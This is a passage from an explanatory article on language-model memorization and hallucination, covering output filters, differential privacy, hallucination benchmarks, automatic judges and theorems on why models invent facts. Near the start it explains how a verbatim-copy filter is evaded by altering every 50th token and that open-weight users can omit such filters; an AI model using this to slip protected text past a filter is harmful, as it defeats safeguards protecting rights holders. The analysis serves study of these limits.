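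An output filter compares the model's output with an index of protected text and blocks long matches, so it does not depend on the model's behaviour. One compact index is a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To store a string, a program runs it through several hash functions, each of which selects one bit to set to 1. To check a string, the program uses the same hash functions to select bits and reads their values. If any bit is 0, the string is not in the index, and if all are 1, it probably is.

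A changed word selects different bits, so this check finds only exact matches. Suppose a filter blocks any match of 50 tokens, and a model outputs a 1,000-token passage with every 50th token changed. The output is 98% identical to the original, but its longest exact match is 49 tokens, so the filter lets all of it through. Ippolito and colleagues made this objection in the 2023 paper *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, and they also counted near-verbatim copies, according to Xiong and colleagues.

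For the *Gatsby* passage discussed earlier, the exact version made up only about a fifth of the total probability of a copy, so blocking only that version would leave most of the risk. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that counting copies with up to five token edits per passage raised the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that Llama 3.1 70B would almost certainly reproduce within 100,000 attempts from 12.3% to at least 18.7%.

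Some commercial services use filters. Liu and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty response labelled "recitation", with the title of the matched book. However, the same model had reproduced most of the first Harry Potter novel in the tests by Ahmed and colleagues. Filters also can't prevent copying by open-weight models, because anyone who runs the model can leave the filter out.

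### What happens to factual accuracy

Models also learn facts through repetition, so removing repeated text to reduce copying could make them less accurate. Lee and colleagues did not test whether deduplication has this effect, but they warned that it might harm tasks such as answering questions from memory, and that repeated text sometimes credits a source. The loss of accuracy may be small, because deduplication removes repeated wording but keeps different descriptions of the same fact, which seem to be better for learning it.

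The evidence on the goldfish loss is better but indirect. The models that Hans and colleagues trained with it scored about the same as ordinary ones on standard benchmarks. Adding Wikipedia to the training data improved their answers to yes-or-no questions as much as it did for an ordinary model. In the severe test with 100 articles, the goldfish models' continuations scored 75% for similarity in meaning to the originals, compared with 97% after ordinary training and 5% for a model that had not seen the articles. None of these tests counts false statements, and a skipped token may be a name or a date that the model then has to guess unless it has learned the fact from another sentence.

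Refusals and filters that act only on the output cannot erase the model's knowledge, but they can block text that a user legitimately wants, such as a licence or a quotation. The rise in perplexity after text is removed from the weights suggests that the model may also lose knowledge, but perplexity does not measure factual accuracy.

The most direct measurements concern differential privacy. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, gave models the titles of encyclopaedia articles and had them write the articles. A program split each generated article into claims and checked them against the real Wikipedia article. The table shows the average share of claims that were correct.

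| Model | AI topics | Science topics | Random older articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9% | 50.4% | 26.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4% | 50.3% | 28.7% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 43.2% | 39.5% | 22.0% |
| GPT-2 XL 1.5B | 27.7% | 39.1% | 17.6% |

VaultGemma was less accurate than the ordinary Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models on every set. Neither comparison is perfect, since Gemma 2 was trained on the same mixture of data but is twice as large, and Gemma 3 is the same size but was trained on different data. On science topics, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released before those Wikipedia articles existed.

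Fine-tuning with differential privacy also reduced accuracy. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including the ones on AI. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of its claims on the AI topics were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%, while private fine-tuning gave 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. Human annotators often disagreed with the program about individual claims, but they also rated the privately trained model's articles as less well supported. Facts GPT-J had learned in its original, non-private training were largely unaffected.

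Ramesh and colleagues attribute the errors partly to the noise, which spreads probability over more tokens. The model then often gives a false fact in place of one it failed to learn, rather than just omitting it, so a remedy for copying can increase hallucination.

They also trained GPT-2 for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, to test how often a fact must occur for the model to learn it. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that occurred once per pass. With ε = 30, a fact had to occur 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all, and with ε = 13 or less the model did not learn even those facts. The experiment had only five facts at each frequency, and its thresholds do not carry over to large-scale training. VaultGemma answered some trivia questions correctly with ε = 2, probably because its much larger batches reduce the effect of the noise.

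## Measuring false answers given from memory

To measure how often a model invents facts, a tester can ask it short questions with known answers and give it no documents or search tool. The model then has to rely on what it learned in training. Longer answers are closer to everyday use but harder to score, because one paragraph can contain a dozen claims to check.

### Short questions

A reply to a short question can be correct, wrong or an abstention. Testers combine the counts in four ways:

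accuracy = correct answers / all questions

wrong answers per question = wrong answers / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers / all responses that were not correct

net score = 100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) / all questions

The hallucination rate is the proportion of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of its answers are false. A model that gets 90 questions out of 100 right, gets 5 wrong and declines 5 has a rate of 50%. A model that gets 10 right, gets 45 wrong and declines 45 has the same rate, although it gives nine times as many false answers.

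These measures can disagree on the same test, as they do on AA-Omniscience, which is run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. In early November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was listed as the most accurate model on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 68% of questions correct and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so the model gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Those 22 were among the 32 per 100 that it didn't answer correctly, which makes its hallucination rate 22/32, or about 69%.

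Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. If *c* is its accuracy in per cent, then

*c* − 0.11 × (100 − *c*) = 54,

which gives an accuracy of about 59%.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68 | about 59 |
| Wrong | about 22 | 4 to 5 |
| Abstained or partly correct | about 10 | about 37 |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |
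| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Carbon answered fewer questions correctly but scored higher, because it gave far fewer wrong answers. A third model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, so a different model led on each of the three published measures. Argon was not among the top three for net score, so its accuracy must have been below 50%.

The ranking also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, which is one point in the net score. If the penalty were *k* points, Fable would score 68 − 22*k* and Carbon about 58.6 − 4.6*k*, and the two would tie at a penalty of about 0.54. Someone who checks every answer might set the penalty below that and prefer Fable. A clinic where nobody checks the answers should set it well above one.

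### How the questions were made

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test whose first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 drew facts from authoritative publications and turned them into questions with short, exact answers. It tried the questions on models from several companies to check that they were hard enough, and rewrote ambiguous ones. For example, it replaced "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" with a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about the date on which the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer depends on one web page and has nothing to do with programming. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 might favour models from the same family.

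The instructions tell each model that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer. The published rates therefore apply to models given this instruction, and a chatbot without it may guess more often.

A second model grades the replies, using four grades instead of three. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. Partly correct replies do not change the net score, but they count in the denominator of the hallucination rate. An admission of ignorance followed by two possible names counts as an abstention.

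In November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version of the test could halve the penalty for wrong answers, which would put Fable and Carbon almost level, at about 57 and 56.

Version 1.1, launched in October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions, which no longer separate strong models because most of them answer correctly. Most models score lower as a result. Suppose a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, and the tester then removes 50 of the questions it got right:

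| | 100 questions | 50 questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 20% |
| Net score | 40 | −20 |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 50% |

Two of the model's three scores have fallen sharply without any change to the model. The best net score rose from 4.8 to 54 between November 2025 and November 2026, even though the questions had become harder.

Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private, since developers could train on anything public. Across 86 models, net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, so there is no sign that models gained from training on the public questions.

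### Why news reports give other percentages

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, The Decoder reported that it had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. Out of every 100 questions, the model failed to answer 43 correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 86% of those 43, or about 37. That is about 0.65 wrong answers for every correct one (37/57). The website Live in the Future reported 1.51 confident false answers for every correct one because it divided 86 by 57, which are percentages of different totals.

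Those launch figures also predate the new question set and a change in August 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the model that grades the replies and updated its published scores. An article written at a model's launch may therefore give a different percentage from the current page, even though both were correct when published. The page also lists some models more than once, at different settings for how much they reason before answering.

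On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with a hallucination rate of 4.2%, measured on an internal test. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company changed the figure to 2% that afternoon and had restored 4.2% by the next evening. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version and test set-up. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's technical report on the model did not give the number of test questions. Without knowing the questions and how many there were, nobody can compare Astra's 4.2% with Carbon's 11%.

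### Checking long answers claim by claim

A long answer is rarely all true or all false. The usual approach is to split it into single claims, look for evidence on each and report the share that the evidence supports. FActScore, published by Min and colleagues in 2023, and SAFE, published by Wei and colleagues in 2024, established this method. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, report that most later studies still used SAFE, which works as follows:

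1. A language model splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own, so "she" becomes a name.
2. For each claim, the model writes a search query and receives short excerpts from Google's results. It does this five times, taking earlier results into account.
3. The model decides whether the excerpts support the claim.

Suppose a chatbot writes: "Mary Shelley was born in London in 1797. She published *Frankenstein* anonymously in 1818 and dedicated it to her husband."

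| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Mary Shelley was born in London | Supported |
| Mary Shelley was born in 1797 | Supported |
| Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* in 1818 | Supported |
| The first edition was anonymous | Supported |
| Mary Shelley dedicated *Frankenstein* to her husband | False: she dedicated it to her father, William Godwin |

Four of the five claims are supported, so the answer scores 80%. If the splitting model had treated "published anonymously in 1818" as one claim, the same answer would have scored three out of four, or 75%. Two studies that split text differently can therefore report different rates for identical output.

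Padding and vagueness both raise the score. If the chatbot added five easy facts, such as that *Frankenstein* is a novel and that London is in England, it would score 90% with the same error. If it instead replaced the error with "She dedicated it to a member of her family", which is true, it would score 100% while telling the reader less. Some tests also measure recall, the share of relevant facts that the answer includes, to discourage short or empty answers. The tester also has to decide whether to leave out remarks that can't be confirmed or refuted by searching, such as "the novel was ahead of its time", or count them as unsupported.

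Claim-by-claim checking also misses errors in how claims relate to each other. The misleading sentence about Isaiah Thomas in the basketball report discussed earlier would pass because his score was correct.

Another limitation is that easy questions leave little room to tell strong models apart. LongFact, the question set published with SAFE, covers topics that are well documented online, and Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate of only about 1% on it, even without a search tool. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-5 with search scored 95.1%, and about 3% of the reference answers are themselves thought to be wrong.

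### A harder test with follow-up questions

HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues built to be more demanding, has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the questions on research papers come from papers with between 5 and 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. After each of the tested model's first two answers, another language model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question, so each conversation has three answers.

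In the first three subjects, the instructions require a citation for each factual claim. The judge, a system built on GPT-5-mini, checks whether the cited work exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For example, one model's response cited the right paper for the claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge, but according to that paper, SimpleQA's answers should not change over time.

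This standard is stricter than truth alone, because a true claim with a wrong citation also fails. The rates are therefore not directly comparable with those from AA-Omniscience.

The judge differs from SAFE mainly in that it can open web pages and PDFs and select the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, whereas SAFE uses only search excerpts. It also checks after each search whether it has enough evidence, and runs at most five searches. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the first three subjects and judged five randomly chosen claims per answer, or up to 1,500 claims per subject. Sampling stops long answers from dominating the result, but it does not correct for padding, because a random sample contains on average the same share of easy claims as the whole answer. The citation requirement probably does more to limit padding, since each extra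 fact needs a source.

For programming, the judge marks a whole answer as a hallucination if it contains a made-up package, installation command or function. An example is a call to a real Python function with a nonexistent `ignore_comments` option. The table gives hallucination rates for two of the strongest models of late 2025.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
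| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

The average mixes shares of claims with shares of whole answers, so the separate columns are more informative. The *HalluHard* website gives a figure of about 30% for both models with search, but that is accurate only for Opus. The smallest model tested, GPT-5-nano, averaged 85.1%.

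Web search helped most with research and medical questions. It did not help GPT-5.2 with legal questions or Opus with programming, where the rates rose slightly. Its main effect was to reduce invented references, as the results for research questions show:

| Model | Reference wrong | Content unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
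| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

The judge is instructed to mark the content as unsupported whenever the reference fails, so the second column includes the failures in the first. Excluding the failed references shows how often a model cites a real work but misreports it, an error that a reader would miss by checking only that the paper exists. For GPT-5.2 with search, this is (51.6 − 6.4) / (100 − 6.4), or about 48% of the claims with a correct reference. For Opus with search, it is about 24%.

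The models' choice of sources may explain part of the gap between them. Claude cited more encyclopaedic pages, while GPT cited more research papers, which are often PDFs that the models could not open from a link. If a model has seen only a paper's abstract but cites it for a detail in the full text, it is likely to get that detail wrong.

Hallucination rates rose during the conversation in the three subjects with citations. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their earlier mistakes. They found that 3% to 20% of the wrong references in first answers to research questions reappeared later. The rate for programming fell, probably because the follow-up questions became narrower. A test with only one question per conversation would miss both trends.

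More reasoning helped some models. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% at the low setting, then rose to 33.5% at medium and fell to 25.7% at high. Opus's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Changing the decoding temperature had almost no effect on the two models Fan and colleagues tested for it.

A smaller experiment used 350 short questions, some about obscure artworks and little-cited papers and others about invented works. Models often declined to answer questions about invented works but tended to guess when the work was real but obscure. A test that used only invented works would therefore make a model look more cautious than it is.

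### Errors of automatic judges

All these rates depend on a judge that also makes mistakes. To measure those mistakes, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took around ten hours. The table shows how often the students agreed with each other, and how often each automatic judge agreed with their consensus.

| Comparison | Reference | Content |
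|---|---|---|
| The two students | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's judge came closest to the students' judgments on content and cost about a third as much as the OpenAI judge. A gap of three percentage points is only about four claims, so the ranking of the judges is uncertain.

Missing context caused about half of the cases in which SAFE was wrong and HalluHard's judge was right. For example, SAFE rejected a correct claim about a physics review because the search excerpts did not include the relevant passage. HalluHard's judge wrongly rejected a reference because the page range ended at 644 instead of 645, and a real court decision because it could not confirm the page numbers online. It also accepted a claim that a trademark ruling sets out a general rule about puns, but a human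 checker could not find that rule in the ruling.

People disagree about such cases too. One student wanted a claim's specific terms to appear in the source, while the other accepted a clear paraphrase.

Short answers are easier to grade, but the grading can still be inconsistent. The grading instructions that Jackson and colleagues published require a number to be correct to the last significant figure, yet they give "1.75" as a correct answer for a height of 1.73 metres. They also accept "100.2 million" when the correct value is 100 million but mark "28.1 million" as only partly correct when the correct value is 28 million, so a grader that follows one example will contradict another.

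Judge errors distort low rates most. If *h* is the true share of hallucinated claims, *m* the share of those that the judge misses and *f* the share of sound claims that it wrongly flags, then

measured rate = *h* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*) × *f*.

Suppose *m* and *f* are both 12%, which would give about the same agreement on content as HalluHard's judge. A true rate of 75% would appear as 69%, and one of 30% as about 35%. But a true rate of 5% would appear as about 16%, and most of the flagged claims would be sound. As models improve, testers will need either more accurate judges or people to recheck the claims the judge flags and a sample of those it passes.

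## Why a model trained only on true text still invents facts

Models produce some hallucinations by learning and repeating false statements in the training data. However, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proved that pretraining creates pressure towards hallucination even when every training text is true. The proof shows that a pretrained model will generate false statements if it cannot tell them from true ones, and that no model can tell them apart when a fact follows no pattern and is missing from the training data. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

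### Using a generator as a classifier

A language model assigns a probability to every text, so it can serve as a classifier that labels a text valid if its probability is above a chosen threshold. Kalai and colleagues imagine testing this classifier on an equal mix of valid texts and errors. The valid texts are sampled from the training distribution, and the errors are picked at random from the *E* plausible ones. The threshold is 1/*E*.

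Theorem 1 of the *Nature* version relates the two uses of the model:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − *V*/*E* − δ.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| err | Share of the model's generated texts that are errors |
| err_iiv | Share of the "is it valid" test that the classifier gets wrong |
| *V*/*E* | Number of valid texts divided by the number of plausible errors |
| δ | Gap between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the share of the training distribution that those texts make up |

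The theorem holds for a language model of any design, provided only that the set of plausible texts is finite and the training distribution contains no errors.

This follows from the two mistakes the classifier can make. If it accepts an error, the model must give that error a probability above 1/*E*. That error makes up only 1/(2*E*) of the test, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears there.

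If the classifier rejects valid texts, part of the training distribution lies below the threshold. When δ is small, the model also places about that much of its own probability below the threshold. Very little of that probability can go to valid texts, because there are at most *V* of them and each has a probability of at most 1/*E*, so the rest goes to errors. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

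Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, which is slightly higher. The classifier therefore rejects every date. It is right about all the errors, which make up half of the test, and wrong about the true date, which makes up the other half. Its error rate is 50%, and δ is zero because no date is above the threshold. The theorem then gives

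err ≥ 2 × 50% − 1/364 − 0 = 99.7%.

The model picks a wrong date 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%, so the bound is almost exact here.

### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn spelling from patterns that recur throughout its training data, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from such patterns. Kalai and colleagues call facts like the birthday arbitrary. They represent them mathematically as questions that each have one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. In the training data, the response to such a question is either the correct answer or an abstention, such as "I don't know".

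The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once in the training data. Suppose ten examples state birthdays: five give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give the birthday of a different person who is mentioned nowhere else. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%, even though two of the four people appear only once.

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate missing mass, the probability that the next example will be one that has not appeared before. His estimate is this rate, the share of examples seen exactly once. To see why this works, we can remove one of the ten examples at random and look for its fact among the other nine. The fact is missing only if the example was a singleton, which happens 20% of the time. The next birthday from the same source therefore has roughly a 20% chance of being new.

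The model has no information about a birthday it never saw in training, so the proof can treat the date as if someone had drawn it after training ended. No classifier fixed before the draw can do better than chance on such dates, so its error rate on the test is at least about half the missing mass. By Theorem 1, the model generates errors at a rate at least about twice the classifier's, which makes the lower bound about the whole missing mass.

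Theorem 3 states the result with its corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/*E*_min − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where sr is the singleton rate, *N* is the number of training examples and *E*_min is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and an abstention. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the bound works out as follows.

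| Training examples | Singleton rate | 2/364 | (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* | Lower bound on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 20% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 1 million | 20% | 0.5% | 11.8% | 7.7% |

The figure for one million examples is lower because the bound includes a cautious allowance for chance, which is larger in small samples. The lower figure does not mean that a model trained on less data makes fewer errors. With fewer than about 330,000 examples, the bound falls below zero and is useless.

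The theorem also gives an upper bound on the error rate of a simple algorithm that memorises every answer it has seen. On other questions, it abstains as often as answers in the training data do and otherwise guesses at random. The bound is 20.1% with 100 million examples and 21.2% with one million. For large datasets, the singleton rate is therefore close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve on such facts.

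These percentages are wrong answers as a share of all responses, so they are not comparable with the hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience.

Kalai and Vempala had proved a similar bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), but only for text generated without a prompt, and they did not consider abstentions. The newer theorem shows that adding "I don't know" to the training data does not solve the problem. An abstention in that data reflects what its writer did not know, which is a poor guide to the questions the model cannot answer correctly.

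### Calibration and finished products

The theorem allows a model to make no errors by answering every question with "I don't know", because its lower bound on errors subtracts δ, a measure of one kind of miscalibration. Suppose 80% of the training responses to a birthday question give an answer and 20% say "I don't know". The model that always abstains gives "I don't know" a probability of 100% instead of 20%, so δ is 80%. Twice the model's error rate as a classifier is also 80%, so subtracting δ cancels it and the bound falls just below zero.

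Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave too little total probability to the texts above the threshold, raising all their probabilities slightly would reduce the training loss. Training should therefore bring δ close to zero, provided the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment. A small δ does not require much knowledge, since even a model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero.

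Later training need not preserve calibration. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the pretrained model was well calibrated and the model after reinforcement learning was less so. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models. As a counterexample to its being inevitable for all models, they describe a program that has a database of answers and a calculator and responds "I don't know" to everything else. In a talk about the work, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) added that later training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

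Results from finished models support this. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Argon rarely gives a wrong answer when it cannot give the right one. Pretraining may still have encouraged it to guess, but later training or instructions can evidently suppress most of its guesses. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that training can teach models to refuse to answer when they are uncertain. Kalai and colleagues blame the remaining guesses largely on tests that give no credit for abstaining.

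Poor calibration does not by itself prevent errors. A model that answers "1 January" whenever it does not know a birthday is badly calibrated, so Theorem 1 gives no useful bound, but nearly all of those answers are wrong. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) study this problem in the 2024 framework and define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. If true statements are rare, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone does not prevent this. Under these assumptions, a model can reliably avoid hallucinating only by keeping to statements in its training data, which may include "I don't know".

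### Invented references and poor models

Invented references do not fit the singleton account well. Authors and publishers want people to find their work, so a paper's details usually appear on several websites, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists. The singleton rate should therefore be low, yet models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that it does not contradict Theorem 3, which gives only a minimum error rate. They suggest that the model may be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

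The clearest example of a poor model in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" is a trigram model, an older type that predicts each word from the two words before it. The openings "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so a trigram model has to give them the same probabilities for the next word. If "her mind" and "his mind" are the only options, and each opening has one correct ending, the model will be wrong at least half of the time, however much data it is trained on.

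In a newer example from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

Poor storage is a plausible explanation for errors in references too, since GPT-4.1 garbled some that had thousands of citations in the experiment described earlier. But this explanation is harder to test than the singleton account. A developer with access to the training data can count singletons before training a model. The poor-model explanation requires measuring how badly a particular model separates real references from false ones, because the theory does not predict it.

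### Experiments on the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the 2024 theorem by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. It then generated 10,000 statements of its own, and any combination that did not match a real film counted as a hallucination.

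As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. The theorem's lower bound is roughly the singleton rate minus miscalibration. Miscalibration also rose, so the share of false statements could stay well below the singleton rate.

They then fine-tuned two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, two older families of language models, on invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower singleton rates again led to fewer hallucinations, but the relation varied so much with model type and size that Miao and Kearns treat the theorem as a qualitative guide. Knowing a corpus's singleton rate is therefore not enough to predict a particular model's error rate.

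They also changed calibration while keeping the singleton rate fixed. At the end of training, they repeated a random 5% of the biographies ten times, which made the model overconfident about those facts and less likely to produce uncertain ones. In the smallest T5 model, hallucinations fell by about 40%. The model's accuracy at completing facts from a prompt stayed about the same, although it would have kept improving under ordinary training.

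The same late repetition increased hallucinations in GPT-2. Repeating the examples at the start of training reduced them, but only by 8–10%. Current chatbots resemble GPT-2 more than T5 because they predict each token from the ones before it, so the 40% figure is probably too optimistic for them. Repetition is also the main cause of verbatim copying. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may also mention the repeated facts too often.

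The experiments support the predicted direction of both effects, but only in small, old models trained on simple facts. They were also not a fully independent check, since Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that published it.

### New statements that are true

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object to the 2024 theorem's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Because false statements vastly outnumber true ones, this assumption makes a new statement almost certain to be false, so a model could never make a discovery. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays, but a chemist can often tell which untested compounds are promising.

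A related problem is that the 2024 framework counts a statement as a fact only if the source of the training data could produce it, as Das and Srivastava explain. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it stated something true that is not in Wikipedia.

Uzunoglu and colleagues instead set aside a group of plausible candidates, each with a probability of being true between α and β. If γ is the average probability for the candidates that the model generates, then

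expected discoveries / expected false candidates = γ/(1 − γ).

If one candidate in four is true, the model produces three false ones for every discovery. They also show that the singleton rate limits discovery from both sides. Leaving out the corrections for calibration and sample size,

α × (1 − ρ) × sr ≤ share of output that is a discovery ≤ β × sr,

where ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that are not plausible candidates. With a singleton rate of 20%, α = 10%, β = 50% and ρ = 30%, between 1.4% and 10% of the output would be discoveries. The range is wide, and α and β are hard to estimate for a real field of science, so the formula is better at showing the direction of the effect than its size.

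Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models from two open-weight families to propose either chemical formulas with given properties or changes to DNA sequences. They counted an output as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result published after the model's knowledge cutoff. Training sets with more singletons consistently led to more discoveries, but the relation weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated.

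This objection does not affect Theorem 1, which makes no assumption about which unseen statements are true. It does not affect Theorem 3 either, because that theorem applies only to facts without a pattern, but this restriction means it covers fewer questions than its simple form suggests. In practice, reducing the number of singletons, or training a model to avoid anything new, could also prevent some correct discoveries.

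### Other impossibility results

Other theorems that appear to show hallucination is unavoidable use different standards. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a computable ground-truth function on every input. By that standard, "I don't know" is also a failure whenever the function has an answer. The proof therefore does not rule out a model, such as the database and calculator, that abstains on questions it cannot answer.

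Other results concern generation in the limit, where a "language" is a set of valid strings. The generator receives more and more examples of an unknown language from a known list of candidates, and has to produce new strings from the same language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that this is possible for every countable list of candidates, meaning one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. After some finite point, their algorithm makes no more errors.

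To avoid invalid output, the algorithm described in *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) builds a sequence of candidate languages that fit all the examples, each contained in the one before, and generates from one far along the sequence. Suppose the candidates are the even numbers, the multiples of 4 and the multiples of 8, and the examples so far are 8, 16 and 24. Another multiple of 8 is valid whichever candidate is correct. But if the correct language is the even numbers, a generator that produces only multiples of 8 misses three quarters of it.

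With three candidates, further examples would eventually settle the question. For most infinite lists of candidates, they never do. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that in those cases a generator cannot have both validity, meaning it never hallucinates, and breadth, meaning it can produce every valid string that was not among the examples. The proof covers any system that writes one token at a time, including current language models.

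However, few users need full breadth, which requires a model to be able to produce every true statement. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes an algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei that, for any countable list of candidate languages, can cover half of the true language and still stop making errors after a finite time. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because the generator is not allowed to repeat the examples, and these may make up the other half.

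Panigrahi and colleagues also show that allowing more errors does not always increase breadth. For some uncountable collections, no generator can guarantee to cover any positive share of the language, however many errors it makes. In a setting where the generator must also produce the most important strings on time, however, *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) finds that some errors are unavoidable, but a low error rate is enough to give useful coverage.

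These results assume that the generator sees only valid examples and never abstains. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that the conflict disappears for every countable list if the generator also receives strings labelled as invalid. Pretraining on true text provides no such labels, but later training can when people or automatic judges mark a model's answers as wrong.

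## How noisy examples, new facts and rewards teach a model to invent

Pretraining encourages a model to guess even when every training text is true. Developers can add to the problem through the examples, facts and rewards they use, which are largely under their control.

### References that go beyond their data

Data-to-text systems, which turn tables and records into prose, traditionally learned from pairs of a data record and a reference text for the system to imitate. WikiBio, a large early collection, has 728,321 such pairs. In each pair, the data is the infobox of a Wikipedia biography and the reference is the article's first sentence. Nobody wrote these sentences from the infoboxes, so the two often contain different facts.

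Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, give this example of an infobox, including its odd entry for genre:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Birth name | Michael Dahlquist |
| Born | December 22, 1965, Seattle, Washington |
| Died | July 14, 2005 (aged 39), Skokie, Illinois |
| Genres | Male |
| Occupation | Drummer |
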